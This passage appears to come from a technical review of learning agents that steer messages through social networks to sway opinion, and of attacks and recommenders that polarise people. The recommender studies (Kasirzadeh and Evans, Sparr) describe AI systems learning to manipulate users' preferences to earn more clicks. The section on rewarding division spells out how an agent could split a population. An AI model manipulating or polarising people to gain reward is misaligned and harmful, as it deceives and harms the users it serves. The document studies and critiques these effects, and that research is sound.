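Working out such odds for every group of carriers in a large network would be too slow. The algorithms use a rule called softmax, or the Boltzmann distribution, which makes better options more likely without making them certain:

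probability of an option = e^(its gain / temperature) / (sum of e^(gain / temperature) over all options)

At a very low temperature, a carrier nearly always picks the best option, and at a very high one she picks almost evenly. Nayak and colleagues set the temperature to 0.015 in their networks of 1,000 nodes, which would make each carrier choose Tom 83% of the time, for an expected gain of 0.266. A temperature of about 0.062 would reproduce the ideal odds for Tom and Priya, but that value won't suit everyone else. With two options, some temperature always gives the ideal odds, but with three or more, softmax can usually only come close.

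### Choosing one step ahead

DAMO (Decentralized Algorithm for Opinion Maximization) is the simplest of the four algorithms. At each step, software at every carrier calculates the one-step gain for each of her neighbours, converts the gains into softmax probabilities and uses them to draw one neighbour as the recipient. The agent's source chooses its own recipients in the same way. Nobody coordinates the carriers, and the calculation covers only immediate neighbours.

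It also doesn't account for duplicates, because the gain formula treats every message as new. DAMO may therefore send a persuadable person a message she has already received, even though the repeat won't produce the predicted gain.

### Looking further along the chain

ADMO, the augmented version of DAMO, replaces the one-step gain with a Q-value. The ordinary Q-learning update, for an action a that earns a reward r in state s, is

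new Q(s, a) = (1 − λ) × old Q(s, a) + λ × (r + γ × highest Q-value in the next state)

In the earlier example of this update, the learning rate λ was 0.5 and the discount γ was 0.9. ADMO drops the states and sets λ to 1. For each carrier and each neighbour, it calculates

Q(Maya → Tom) = gain from Tom + γ × highest Q(Tom → anyone except Maya)

Tom's node computes its highest Q-value and passes it to Maya's node. All Q-values start at zero, so after one round of exchanges they equal the one-step gains. After two rounds they also include the gain from the best person Tom could write to, and after four rounds they cover a chain of four people. Nayak and colleagues use four rounds in networks of 1,000 nodes and five in larger ones. Maya's node then applies softmax to the Q-values and draws a neighbour.

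Suppose Maya can send a message to either Tom or Omar. Tom would gain 0.167, but his other friends would gain at most 0.02. Omar would gain only 0.05, but he has a friend who would gain 0.30. DAMO would almost always choose Tom. With two rounds and a discount factor of 0.95, ADMO gives Tom a Q-value of 0.167 + 0.95 × 0.02 = 0.186 and Omar a Q-value of 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.30 = 0.335, so it almost always chooses Omar.

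The discount shrinks during the run. At time t it is

γ = 0.95 × 0.97^t

so it falls from 0.95 at the start to 0.21 at step 50 and to 0.05 at step 100. The reason is that more people forward campaign messages as the run goes on, so a forecast based on current opinions goes out of date sooner. At step 50, Tom's Q-value would be 0.171 and Omar's 0.112, and ADMO would go back to choosing Tom. (The published pseudocode raises the discount to a further power in each round, although the derivation doesn't, so anyone repeating the work would have to choose between them.)

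The calculation assumes that everyone in the chain passes the message on. This is true in the simplified, single-message model, but in the full model a listener forwards the message only with a probability equal to her opinion. If Omar's opinion after hearing from Maya is 0.2, he forwards one in five of the agent's messages that he picks, yet his Q-value includes his friend's full gain of 0.30. ADMO therefore overrates sceptical people whose friends have large gains. It may also count the same gain twice. The rule prevents Tom from sending the message straight back to Maya, but a chain of four can run from Tom to a mutual friend, then to Maya and back to Tom. These chains are common in highly clustered networks such as the Facebook one.

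Nayak and colleagues call this method stateless Q-learning, although it involves no trial and error. ADMO resets its Q-values to zero at every step and calculates each gain from the known update rule. It never compares a predicted gain with the actual gain, so it wouldn't detect it if listeners departed from the rule. The claim that a "learning" agent can sway a population is therefore based on a program that is given a correct model of how each message changes a belief and uses it to plan ahead.

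### Testing combinations before choosing

CAMO is the centralised version of DAMO. A central controller sees the whole network and can therefore coordinate the carriers. At each step it does the following:

1. It calculates softmax probabilities for each carrier from the one-step gains, as in DAMO.
2. It draws one neighbour for every carrier, which gives a complete set of choices called a joint action.
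3. It forecasts everyone's beliefs a few steps ahead if the carriers follow that joint action, and adds up the opinions of the agent's class.
4. It repeats the second and third steps until it has tested 20 joint actions, then carries out the one with the highest forecast total.

The controller uses only the first step of the winning forecast, then observes the real beliefs at the next time step and forecasts again. In a network of 1,000 nodes, it forecasts only four steps ahead because longer forecasts accumulate more errors and take longer to calculate.

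The example of Tom and Priya shows why sampling helps. If two carriers each pick Tom with probability 0.59, a random draw sends them to different people 48% of the time. With five draws, there is a 96% chance that at least one sends them to different people. The controller can then select that draw and get the full 0.310. In a large network, 20 draws are a tiny sample of the 10^233 possible combinations, so the controller can expect to find a better than average combination but is very unlikely to find the best one.

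The forecast relies on three simplifications. The first is that carriers choose independently of one another. The second is that, after the first step, each listener always picks a message of the class she currently favours most. If a listener has opinions of 0.34, 0.33 and 0.33 and her feed has a similar mix, she would pick all three classes about equally often in the simulation, but the forecast has her picking only the first. The forecast therefore overstates how secure a small lead is.

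The third simplification is that the controller tracks only the average evidence each person will have. Suppose a neighbour favours the agent's class most, with an opinion of 0.6, and has a 50% chance of choosing Tom. The forecast adds 0.9 × 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.27 of a message to Tom's evidence, multiplied by his trust weight. Using averages makes the calculation fast but slightly too optimistic. If a neutral listener with a belief strength of 2 has an even chance of receiving one message, her opinion will be either 0.5 or 0.667, which averages 0.583. The forecast instead gives her half a message, which puts her opinion at 1.5 / 2.5 = 0.6.

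ACMO, the last of the four, follows the same procedure as CAMO but draws the joint actions using ADMO's Q-values instead of one-step gains. It therefore proposes routes that reach beyond the immediate neighbours and then tests whole combinations of them. It repeats the Q-value exchange at every step of every forecast.

### Cost and required knowledge

| Algorithm | How carriers choose | Work per time step grows with | What it must know |
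|---|---|---|---|
| DAMO | One-step gains | Neighbours of the node | Each neighbour's belief strength, opinion of the agent's class, forgetting factor and trust weight |
| ADMO | Q-values | Neighbours × rounds | The same, plus the Q-values that neighbours report |
| CAMO | Best of several joint actions drawn from one-step gains | Links in the network × samples × steps forecast | Everyone's opinions of all classes, belief strengths, forgetting factors and trust weights; how often people send personal messages; the whole network; and the position of every source |
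| ACMO | Best of several joint actions drawn from Q-values | Links × samples × steps forecast × rounds | The same as CAMO |

The four algorithms need very different amounts of computation. A preferential-attachment network of 1,000 nodes has about 3,000 links. With 20 samples and four forecast steps, CAMO needs on the order of 240,000 operations per time step on this network, and ACMO, with four rounds of exchanges, needs about 960,000. On the Facebook network, where the forecast length and the number of rounds are both five, ACMO would need about 44 million. A typical node in the 1,000-node network has six neighbours, so DAMO needs about six operations for that node and ADMO needs about 24. Nayak and colleagues ran all four algorithms on 1,000 nodes but only DAMO and ADMO on the larger networks.

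CAMO and ACMO also require every listener to report the class of message she has picked before she sends it. DAMO and ADMO need much less information at any one node, but not necessarily less overall. Every carrier's software needs data on how strongly her friends hold their beliefs and how much they trust a message, and in ADMO the exchanged Q-values carry information from several links away.

Nayak and colleagues suggest that a campaigner could estimate people's opinions and belief strengths from reviews and ratings, and their forgetting factors and trust weights from their past messages. The paper does not cover how to do this estimation, so the algorithms in its simulations use the true values.

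## Results on random networks and a Facebook network

Nayak and colleagues presented their simulations at the INFOCOM networking conference in 2019. Each network had three sources, each with its own message class. One source used a learning agent (DAMO, ADMO, CAMO or ACMO), and the other two were fixed sources whose messages travelled at random. For comparison, they ran a version in which all three sources' messages travelled at random. Every source sent two new messages per step in both versions, so any extra support for the agent's class came from the choice of recipients.

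| Setting | Preferential attachment, small | Preferential attachment, large | Facebook |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nodes | 1,000 | 10,000 | 4,039 |
| Links per node | about 6 | about 6 | about 44 |
| Clustering | low | low | 0.6055 |
| Algorithms tested | all four | DAMO and ADMO | DAMO and ADMO |
| Rounds of Q-value exchange (ADMO) | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Softmax temperature | 0.015 | 0.03 | not stated |

In all three networks, forgetting factors ranged from 0.9 to 1 and trust weights from 0 to 2. Each run lasted 100 steps, and the results are averages over 100 runs.

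### A race to reach new listeners

At the start of a run, the listeners' feeds contain only personal messages, so listeners cannot forward a campaign message until they receive one. A listener who has received one and has a neutral opinion of one third forwards a campaign message in 30% of steps. If each forwarded message reached somebody new, the number of people with a campaign message would grow by 30% per step. It would rise from one to 1,000 in about 26 steps, and to 10,000 in about 35.

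Random spreading is slower than this because many messages go to people who have already heard from the campaign. The agent wastes fewer messages because it tends to choose listeners who have heard little, whose weak beliefs give them high values in the gain formula. These listeners then help to spread the class. With one unit of evidence for each class and f and w both equal to 1, a single message raises a listener's opinion from 0.33 to 0.5. If her feed contains only that class, her chance of forwarding a message in a given step rises from 30% to 45%.

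All four algorithms beat random spreading on the 1,000-node network by what Nayak and colleagues call "a large margin". ACMO won the most support and DAMO the least, with ADMO and CAMO in between. Looking further ahead helped both with a central controller coordinating the carriers (ACMO beat CAMO) and without one (ADMO beat DAMO). Coordination also helped, since CAMO beat DAMO and ACMO beat ADMO.

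On the 10,000-node network, the agent's class gained a large lead, while the random sources influenced only a small fraction of the listeners. The claim that a learning source can "polarize" a population rests on this result.

On the Facebook network, ADMO's final total opinion was about 25% higher than DAMO's. This is a relative difference, such as a mean opinion of 0.50 instead of 0.40. Since a mean opinion can't exceed 1, DAMO's was at most about 0.80.

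### Winning from a bad position

A source's position also affected its success. Nayak and colleagues calculated how closely five measures of a node's centrality tracked the final total opinion of the agent's class on the 1,000-node network.

| Measure of centrality | A node scores high if | Correlation with final opinion |
|---|---|---|
| Current-flow closeness | many short routes connect it to the others | 0.77 |
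| Current-flow betweenness | much of the flow between other nodes passes through it | 0.66 |
| Degree | it has many links | 0.64 |
| Betweenness | it lies on many shortest paths between others | 0.60 |
| Closeness | its shortest paths to the others are short | 0.45 |

The current-flow measures treat the network as an electrical circuit in which every link is a wire with a resistance of 1. Suppose a single link connects Maya and Tom, so the resistance between them is 1. If they also have two mutual friends, current can flow through those friends too, and the resistance falls to 0.5. Their shortest path is one link long in both cases, so ordinary closeness doesn't reflect the difference. Current-flow closeness probably does best here because messages travel along many routes, not just the shortest one.

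In a straight-line fit, a correlation of 0.77 means that current-flow closeness accounts for about 59% of the variation in final opinion, compared with 20% for ordinary closeness. Nayak and colleagues chose current-flow closeness for their graphs because it had the highest correlation of the five measures, so the correlation of 0.77 may be slightly inflated.

They then gave the agent a poor position in the network. Its source had a current-flow closeness of 0.0015, while one random rival was a hub at 0.0033 and the other was in between at 0.00194. A rough calculation suggests that the agent's source had only three or four links. The agent still won more support than either rival.

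This is the more surprising of the paper's two main findings, and it results from the agent's influence over carriers. A badly placed random source has few neighbours, and its messages may circulate among them for a long time. The agent's messages start from the same place, but each carrier passes them towards people who are easier to persuade or better connected. After a few steps, the source's position matters less than the carriers' positions.

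### Why looking ahead paid more on Facebook

The gap between ADMO and DAMO was larger on the Facebook network than on the preferential-attachment networks. Nayak and colleagues attribute this to the communities in the Facebook network, because ADMO can use information from beyond a single community.

Suppose Maya has 44 friends who all know one another, and only one of them, Omar, also has friends elsewhere. By step 20 the agent has moved everyone in the circle to an opinion of 0.9 and a belief strength of 20. Outsiders are still neutral, with one unit of evidence for each class. Everyone's forgetting factor and trust weight are 1.

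DAMO compares only the immediate gains. A message to Omar would gain 0.005, the same as a message to any of Maya's other friends, so DAMO picks him one time in 44. The agent's messages mostly circulate among people who already agree with them.

ADMO looks five links ahead on this network. If Maya writes to Omar, the message can then reach four outsiders, each of whom would gain 0.167 before discounting, so Omar's Q-value is 0.170. If she writes to anyone else, the message must go through Omar next and can reach only three outsiders within five links, so that person's Q-value is 0.087. At a temperature of 0.03, ADMO picks Omar 27% of the time.

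In a preferential-attachment network, two friends of the same person rarely know each other, so nearly every message moves into a different part of the network even if the agent doesn't plan for it. Looking ahead therefore adds less.

Nayak and colleagues' maps of final opinion fit this explanation. With ADMO, support for the agent's class spread beyond its source's community. But the Facebook network also has seven times as many links per node, which gives any selection method more options. A researcher could separate the two effects by shuffling the friendships at random while keeping everyone's number of friends the same. If communities explain the wider gap, shuffling should shrink it.

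ADMO's extra advantage may also be smaller on other parts of Facebook, because SNAP's collection method favours tight groups. Network Repository's *fb-wosn-friends*, a Facebook friendship network of about 63,700 people, has a similar number of links per person (about 39), but its average clustering is only 0.21.

### An uneven contest

The agent chose recipients well, and it could also direct carriers, which the random sources couldn't do. The comparison with random spreading therefore measures both advantages together.

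Comparing ADMO with a simple forwarding rule would help to separate the effect of controlling the carriers from the effect of knowing people's beliefs in detail. Carriers could, for example, always forward each of the agent's messages to the friend with the most links, or to a friend who hasn't yet received it. Neither rule requires knowing anyone's belief strength or trust weight. If one of them did nearly as well as ADMO, most of the benefit would come from controlling the carriers, and the agent's detailed knowledge of beliefs would matter little.

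The simulated carriers also followed every recommendation, which probably helps ADMO more than DAMO. DAMO's forecast covers only the gain from the next recipient, so it depends on one carrier following the advice. ADMO's forecast on the Facebook network covers five recipients in a row, so it depends on five people following the advice. If each person does so 90% of the time, all five do so 59% of the time, and this falls to 3% if each does so half the time. The 25% gap between the two algorithms could therefore narrow considerably among people who follow recommendations less reliably.

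Both rivals were random sources, so neither could respond to the agent. In this model, each listener's opinions of the three classes add up to 1, so whatever the agent's class gains, the other two lose between them. The 2019 results don't show how much of its lead the agent would keep against a rival using the same algorithm.

### More support, but not necessarily more division

The simulations suggest that if people update their beliefs by counting messages and pass messages on as advised, a program that knows their beliefs can win more support than random rivals, even from a worse position. They don't show that the program divides the population, because Nayak and colleagues measured neither the variance of listeners' opinions nor the size of any camps.

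The same success could raise or lower the variance. The table assumes, for simplicity, that every listener fully supports one of the three classes.

| Share supporting the agent's class | Shares supporting the two rivals | Variance for the agent's class | Variance added over all classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 33% | 33% and 33% | 0.22 | 0.67 |
| 85% | 7.5% and 7.5% | 0.13 | 0.27 |
| 10% | 60% and 30% | 0.09 | 0.54 |
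| 40% | 40% and 20% | 0.24 | 0.64 |

Suppose random spreading produces three equal camps, and the agent raises its own camp's share to 85%. The total variance falls from 0.67 to 0.27, so the agent reduces division. But a badly placed source might get only 10% through random spreading and 40% with the agent's help. The total variance then rises from 0.54 to 0.64, because the agent has made a weak camp competitive. This is consistent with Azzimonti and Fernandes's finding that evenly matched bots divide people more than unequal ones do.

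The right baseline is random spreading rather than the start of the run. If everybody begins with a neutral opinion, the variance starts at zero, and all four outcomes in the table are more divided than that.

The average belief became stronger during the run, and it tilted towards the agent's class between steps 20 and 100. The increase in strength is weak evidence that the agent had an effect, because a listener who starts with little evidence usually gains more as messages arrive, whoever sends them.

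The tilt is hard to interpret because it comes from averaging the listeners' evidence rather than their opinions. Suppose Maya has a forgetting factor of 0.99 and a trust weight of 2, and receives one message for the agent's class at every step. Tom has a forgetting factor of 0.9 and a trust weight of 0.2, and receives one message for a rival class at every step. After 100 steps, Maya has about 127 units of evidence from her messages and Tom has 2 from his. Ignoring their starting evidence, the average belief is 98% in favour of the agent's class, although Maya and Tom completely disagree and their mean opinion is 0.5. People who trust messages, remember them and receive many of them therefore dominate the published picture of the average belief.

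### Experiments that would test the claim

No later study seems to have repeated the 2019 experiment with a learning rival, disobedient carriers or a measure of variance, although several studies have tested one of these changes in a different model.

A researcher could add a learning rival by giving one of the random sources the agent's algorithm and starting the two from equally good positions. If the agent still won over most of the population, its success wouldn't depend on having passive opponents. If each captured part of the network, the experiment would be better evidence that learning agents can cause division, although it would show this for two agents rather than one. Jalan and Papachristou (2025), in *Opinion Dynamics with Multiple Adversaries*, found that strategic users with conflicting goals can significantly increase polarisation and disagreement on networks from Twitter,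 Reddit and political blogs. However, their users manipulate others by pretending to hold opinions they don't have, and nobody controls where messages go.

An experiment could vary how often carriers follow the agent's recommendations, from 100% of the time down to zero, with carriers who ignore a recommendation choosing a friend at random. At zero, the agent would control only its own source's two messages per step, so the results would show how much of its success depends on the carriers.

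The closest existing work concerns people who are asked to start a campaign. *Artificial Intelligence for Low-Resource Communities* (2019) describes programmes that train a few homeless young people to pass on information. Some can't be reached in time, and others don't attend the training. An algorithm that planned for replacements outperformed earlier methods by about 60% in simulations. In *Adaptive Influence Maximization* (Guo and Wu, 2020), the planner can respond to a refusal by making the same person a more expensive offer or by approaching somebody else. The 2019 learning agent can't respond in these ways because it doesn't observe whether carriers comply, nor does it need to.

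Both studies suggest that an agent could recover some of the loss by planning for refusals. ADMO could do this by multiplying each future gain by the probability that the next carrier follows the recommendation. It would then favour short routes through reliable people over long routes through less reliable ones.

Tests on more real networks would show whether the large benefit of looking ahead is peculiar to one tightly clustered dataset. Chen and colleagues tested their learned propagators on data from the review site Yelp, but their agent chose what the propagators said, not where messages went. *PACIFIER* (2026) tests more directly whether a learned strategy works on unfamiliar networks. Its agent trained on artificial networks of fewer than 50 nodes, each divided into two camps, and then worked on 15 real Twitter networks with up to 155,599 nodes without further training.

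*PACIFIER* also tracks polarisation throughout each run and scores early, lasting reductions more highly. But its agent tries to reduce polarisation, and its simulated people average their contacts' opinions while staying partly attached to their original views. Its success is evidence that an agent can learn a strategy on small networks and apply it to large ones, but not that the 2019 agent divides people or that the 2019 agent's methods would work equally well on all of those networks.

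The easiest change to the 2019 experiment would be to add a variance measure. The simulation already calculates every listener's opinion of all three classes at every step, so a researcher would only need to save those values for the agent's runs and the random ones, then compare their spread.

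## Rewarding an agent for dividing people

Nayak and colleagues rewarded their agent for total opinion. If the agent were instead rewarded for the variance of the same listeners' opinions, we could work out from the counting rule how it would have to behave, without running a simulation.

### Giving different people different messages

Under the counting rule, each listener's opinion approaches her message share. Once the influence of starting beliefs has faded, the variance of opinions across the population therefore equals the variance of message shares. Extra messages divide people only if they make some people's message shares differ from other people's.

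Suppose the tram town has two equal groups, and everyone receives one message for the tram and one against it at each step. An agent can add an average of two messages per person per step. The table shows where opinions settle.

| Extra messages at each step | Opinion in group 1 | Opinion in group 2 | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two for the tram to everyone | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0 |
| Four for the tram to each person in group 1, none to group 2 | 0.83 | 0.50 | 0.0278 |
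| Two for the tram to each person in group 1, two against it to each person in group 2 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.0625 |
| The same, but a quarter of the extra messages reach the wrong group | 0.625 | 0.375 | 0.0156 |

An agent with only one class of message, like the 2019 agent, can still divide the town by neglecting half of it. But it produces less than half as much variance as an agent that supplies both sides with messages.

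In the last row, each person in group 1 gets 1.5 extra messages for the tram and 0.5 against, so her message share is 2.5/4 = 0.625. In general, if a fraction ℓ of the extra messages leaks into the wrong group, the variance is (1 − 2ℓ)² times what it would be without leakage. A 10% leak reduces the variance by 36%, and a 50% leak reduces it to zero. Leakage matters much less for an agent rewarded for total opinion, because a favourable message raises the total whichever group receives it.

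A listener whose opinion and feed are both at 0.75 forwards nine favourable messages for every unfavourable one. This helps the agent divide people when she writes to her own group, because it strengthens the group's view, but hurts the agent when she writes to the other group, because it brings that group closer to her view. The 2019 agent's control over carriers would therefore be especially useful for causing division, since the agent could keep each side's messages within one group.

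The new reward also changes who should get a message. Suppose the agent has one message for the tram, Maya's opinion is 0.8 and Tom's is 0.2. Both have a belief strength of 2, and f and w equal 1. A message to Tom raises the total opinion by 0.267 but cuts the variance of the two opinions from 0.09 to 0.028. A message to Maya raises the total by only 0.067 but increases the variance to 0.111. To divide people with messages of one class, the agent should send them to people who already agree with them.

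Some variance would remain even if everyone had the same long-run message share, because messages arrive at random. For example, if a listener with f = 0.95 hears one message per step, equally likely to be for or against, her opinion fluctuates around 0.5 with a variance of about 0.006. A run without the agent would show how much of the final variance comes from this randomness.

### Listeners who keep a private opinion

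Two mathematical studies of deliberate division use the Friedkin–Johnsen model, in which people average opinions instead of counting messages. Each person has a private opinion that never changes and a current opinion that she keeps revising:

new opinion = (private opinion + sum of w × neighbour's opinion) / (1 + sum of w)

Here w is the strength of the link to each neighbour. Each person's private opinion is weighted like one more neighbour with a link strength of 1, so some disagreement remains when private opinions differ.

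Suppose Maya and Tom have only each other as neighbours, with a link strength of 1. Each settles at two-thirds of their own private opinion plus one-third of the other's. If both private opinions are 0.5, both people stay at 0.5. If an attacker changes Maya's private opinion to 0, she settles at 1/6 and Tom at 1/3. If the attacker also changes Tom's private opinion to 1, they settle at 1/3 and 2/3. The variance of their settled opinions is 0.007 after the first change and 0.028 after the second, so the second change adds three times as much as the first.

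### Taking over accounts

Chen and Rácz consider an attacker who takes over k accounts and sets their private opinions to any values between 0 and 1. Everyone, including the captured accounts, then follows the averaging rule until opinions settle. The attacker does best by setting every opinion they change to 0 or 1, because polarisation and disagreement are both convex functions of the private opinions. Their graphs curve upwards, so the highest point lies at one end of the range.

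Chen and Rácz also proved limits on the damage:

- Polarisation, which is the variance multiplied by the number of people, rises by at most 3k.
- Disagreement, which is summed over all links, rises by at most 8 × d × k, where d is the largest total link strength that any one person has.

The limits exist because a change in one private opinion spreads through the network without growing in total. When the attacker lowered Maya's private opinion by 0.5, her settled opinion fell by 1/3 and Tom's by 1/6, a total of 0.5. Capturing k accounts therefore moves all the settled opinions by at most k in total. The squares of these movements add at most k to polarisation, and moving people who were already far from the mean adds at most another 2k. Disagreement has a higher limit because moving one person's opinion affects all of their links.

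In a population of n people, the variance can therefore rise by at most 3k/n. An attacker who captures 1% of the accounts can't raise it by more than 0.03.

Chen and Rácz ran simulations with 1,000 people on Erdős–Rényi networks, preferential-attachment networks and networks with two communities that leaned in opposite directions. With most methods of choosing which accounts to capture, polarisation and disagreement rose roughly in proportion to k, the number captured. The most effective method tried setting each remaining account to each extreme opinion, kept the best change and repeated this k times. It requires knowing every link and private opinion, but some cruder methods did nearly as well. In the two-community networks, capturing random accounts and giving them random extreme opinions reduced polarisation.

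Chen and Rácz also used opinions and contacts from 548 Twitter users who discussed a 2013 election in Delhi, and from about 550 Reddit users who posted about politics. The table gives the results of the most effective method, which they ran separately for each measure.

| Accounts captured | Twitter polarisation | Twitter disagreement | Reddit polarisation | Reddit disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
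| 0 | 0.29 | 0.48 | 0.07 | 0.09 |
| 20 | 2.34 | 2.12 | 0.72 | 1.14 |
| 50 | 3.89 | 4.17 | 0.88 | 2.00 |
| 100 | 6.70 | 6.81 | 0.98 | 2.88 |
| 200 | 15.05 | 11.20 | 1.09 | 4.09 |

Capturing 20 accounts, under 4% of the total, multiplied polarisation by eight on Twitter and by ten on Reddit, in both cases from a tiny base. The Twitter users' variance rose from 0.0005 to 0.0043, which is what two equal camps at 0.43 and 0.57 would produce. With 200 captured accounts it reached 0.027, equivalent to camps at 0.33 and 0.67. On Reddit, the first 20 accounts added 0.65 to polarisation and the next 180 added only 0.37.

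The figures also include the accounts the attacker captured, so some of the increase is disagreement among those accounts or between them and everyone else. To measure the effect on real users, a researcher would have to leave the captured accounts out of the calculation.

### Giving the attacker a budget

Gaitonde, Kleinberg and Tardos (2020), in *Adversarial Perturbations of Opinion Dynamics in Networks*, instead limit the attacker with a budget B. Everybody starts in agreement, and the attacker may shift any number of private opinions as long as the squares of the shifts add up to no more than B. A few large shifts can therefore use as much of the budget as many small ones.

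They proved that disagreement can never exceed B/4, whatever the size or shape of the network. A strong link pulls two people's opinions together, but it also gives any remaining difference between them more weight in the measure of disagreement. Suppose Maya and Tom both start at 0.5, and the attacker shifts Maya's private opinion to 1 and Tom's to 0. The squared changes add up to 0.5² + 0.5² = 0.5, which requires a budget B of 0.5, so disagreement can be at most 0.125.

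| Link strength | Maya settles at | Tom settles at | Disagreement | Polarisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.92 | 0.08 | 0.069 | 0.347 |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.125 | 0.125 |
| 5 | 0.55 | 0.45 | 0.041 | 0.004 |

When the link between Maya and Tom is weak, they stay far apart, but their difference adds little to disagreement. Strengthening the link gives the difference more weight but eventually shrinks it to almost nothing. Disagreement is highest at a link strength of 0.5.

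If the attacker wants to maximise the sum of polarisation and disagreement, the highest possible value is

B / (1 + λ₂)

where λ₂ is a measure of how well the network holds together. For Maya and Tom, it is twice their link strength. In larger networks, it is small when the population nearly falls apart into two groups with few links between them. The best attack then pushes the two groups in opposite directions. For a given total link strength, the network that best resists this attack is one in which everybody has an equally strong link to everybody else. The counting rule leads to a similar conclusion, since division there depends on how few messages leak between groups.

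Shifting everyone in one direction is easier than dividing them. Gaitonde and colleagues show that an attacker that only wants to move people as far as possible from their original consensus should shift everyone equally in the same direction, and the network then doesn't reduce the effect. With the same budget of 0.5, the attacker could shift both Maya's and Tom's private opinions to 1, and both would stay there. When it shifts them in opposite directions, they pull each other back.

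Gaitonde and colleagues also tightened the limit on how much an attacker who captures k accounts can increase disagreement. The increase can't exceed the smaller of k/4 + 2dk and k/4 + √(nk)/2, and the second limit doesn't depend on how well connected anyone is. With 1,000 people, 10 captured accounts and d = 50, Chen and Rácz's limit is 4,000, while the two newer limits are 1,002.5 and 52.5.

These results assume that people argue with the same contacts who shape their opinions. But people might form their views online while the disagreement that matters is with their neighbours. Gaitonde and colleagues find that such a mismatch typically helps the attacker, because links between neighbours no longer bring their opinions together. They also show how a defender with limited resources can efficiently calculate whom to protect, for instance by reducing their exposure to false news.

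### Polarising people to get more clicks

So far the attacker's goal has been division itself. An agent may also divide people because divided people bring it more reward. *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (Kasirzadeh and Evans, 2021) studies this with a recommender system, a program that chooses which posts to show each user. The system received one point for every click and nothing for changing anyone's views.

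Training used five simulated users. The recommender showed each user 30 posts in a row, choosing each post from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source. A strongly left-wing user, for example, initially clicked on 40% of left-wing posts and 10% of the others, while a centrist clicked on 40% of centrist posts and 20% of the others. The recommender had data on how many posts of each kind it had shown and how many the user had clicked on, but not on the user's preferences.

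Kasirzadeh and Evans built in a backfire effect. Whenever a left-wing user saw a right-wing post, her probability of clicking on left-wing posts increased, up to a maximum of 75%. Right-wing users reacted to left-wing posts in the same way, while centrists did not react to either.

Suppose each opposing post multiplies the strongly left-wing user's probability of clicking on left-wing posts by 1.1. If the recommender shows her only left-wing posts, it gets 30 × 0.4 = 12 clicks on average. If it starts with seven right-wing posts, those bring only 0.7 clicks on average, but they raise her probability of clicking on left-wing posts to the 75% maximum. The remaining 23 left-wing posts then bring an average of 17.25 clicks, for a total of about 18.

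The recommender learned this kind of plan through Q-learning. With left-wing users, it spent roughly the first quarter of the run testing their preferences with centrist and left-wing posts. In the second quarter it showed mainly right-wing posts, which few of them clicked on, and in the second half it showed mainly left-wing ones. It did the reverse with right-wing users and left the centrist's preferences alone. The same three phases appeared with four users it hadn't been trained on.

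Kasirzadeh and Evans call this "user tampering". A recommender tampers if it has learned to make at least one choice that it would not make if its recommendations could not change the user's preferences. They argue that ordinary recommenders have an incentive to do this, because a reward based on clicks counts both the user's click on the recommended post and any extra clicks she makes later because the post changed her.

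One possible remedy is to estimate the user's original preferences and reward the recommender for the clicks that those preferences predict. The recommender would then earn no extra reward by changing the user. But if she became interested in politics on her own, it would keep recommending content that suits her old tastes. Kasirzadeh and Evans consider it an unsolved problem to distinguish natural changes from those the recommender induces.

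The simulation shows that a click-based reward can be enough to make a program polarise people, but this result depends heavily on the backfire effect. Under the counting rule, a right-wing post makes a left-wing listener less left-wing, so the recommender would lose clicks in the second phase. Kasirzadeh and Evans took the effect from research by Bail and colleagues, who found that exposure to opposing views on social media can increase polarisation. Kasirzadeh and Evans deliberately kept their version of the effect simple, and they acknowledge that the simulation is far removed from a real platform; its users never talk to one another, for instance.

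Kasirzadeh and Evans also compared the recommender with a simple rule that chose posts at random for the first third of the run and then stuck with whichever source had done best. The rule earned similar rewards. They find this worrying, because the learning program settled on polarising users every time they retrained it, even though less manipulative strategies earned about as much. But the result also suggests that a designer could forbid polarising users and lose few clicks, at least in this simulation.

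A click-based reward can also divide counting listeners without any such trick. Suppose a recommender is the only source of messages for Maya, whose opinion is 0.6, and Tom, whose opinion is 0.4. Each clicks on a post with a probability equal to their opinion of its class. The recommender gets the most clicks by showing Maya only posts for the tram and Tom only posts against it. Their opinions tend to 1 and 0, and the variance rises from 0.01 towards 0.25. This isn't user tampering by Kasirzadeh and Evans's definition, since the recommender would show the same posts if opinions never changed. So preventing user tampering would not be enough to prevent division.

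### Rewarding clicks on extreme posts

Sparr extended the idea in a master's thesis, *Explicit User Manipulation in Reinforcement Learning Based Recommender Systems* (2022). Each simulated user had a single political belief and saw posts from seven categories, from far left to far right. A post fairly close to a user's belief moved the belief toward it, while one more than half the scale away moved the belief further from it. Users could leave the platform if they saw too many posts that didn't interest them.

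Sparr trained three agents with different rewards and tested them on 1,000 users, alongside random choice and a fixed rule that soon settled on each user's most-clicked category. Random choice and the fixed rule don't learn from rewards. In the table, beliefs run from 0 (far left) to 1 (far right).

| Agent | Clicks that earned a reward | Share of posts clicked | Users who left | Where beliefs ended |
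|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | all | 17% | 100% | almost unchanged |
| Fixed rule | all | 61% | 20% | seven narrow groups |
| Ordinary learner | all | 60% | 15% | peaks near 0.25 and 0.63 |
| Polarising learner | far left and far right | 59% | 18% | near 0.1 and 0.9 |
| Depolarising learner | the three middle categories | 51% | 23% | mostly near 0.38 and 0.63 |

The polarising learner first showed moderate users posts they agreed with. This made them more engaged, and in Sparr's model engaged users are easier to influence. The learner then switched to extreme posts. It did worst with centrists, about half of whom left the platform. If the final camps were about equal in size, the variance among the remaining users would be about 0.16, the same as in the tram town's even split.

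However, the learner was rewarded for making users' views more extreme, not for dividing them. It could have earned just as many points by moving every user to the far right. It produced two camps because the users started on both sides and the nearer extreme was easier to reach. If most users had started on one side, the same reward might have led to a one-sided shift.

The ordinary learner had the same incentive as the one in Kasirzadeh and Evans's study to change users for the sake of later clicks, and opposing posts could repel users, yet extreme views became less common. Sparr notes that the average distance between users' beliefs may still have grown, because the learner reinforced the two existing peaks. The contrast with the earlier result suggests that the outcome depends on how users respond to posts and whether they can leave, as well as on the reward for clicks.

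Sparr cites the lower click rate and extra departures as an argument against using a polarising agent in practice. But compared with the ordinary learner, the click rate is only one percentage point lower and departures are only three percentage points higher. In this model, the platform lost considerably more with the depolarising learner.

### Learning to influence people who talk to each other

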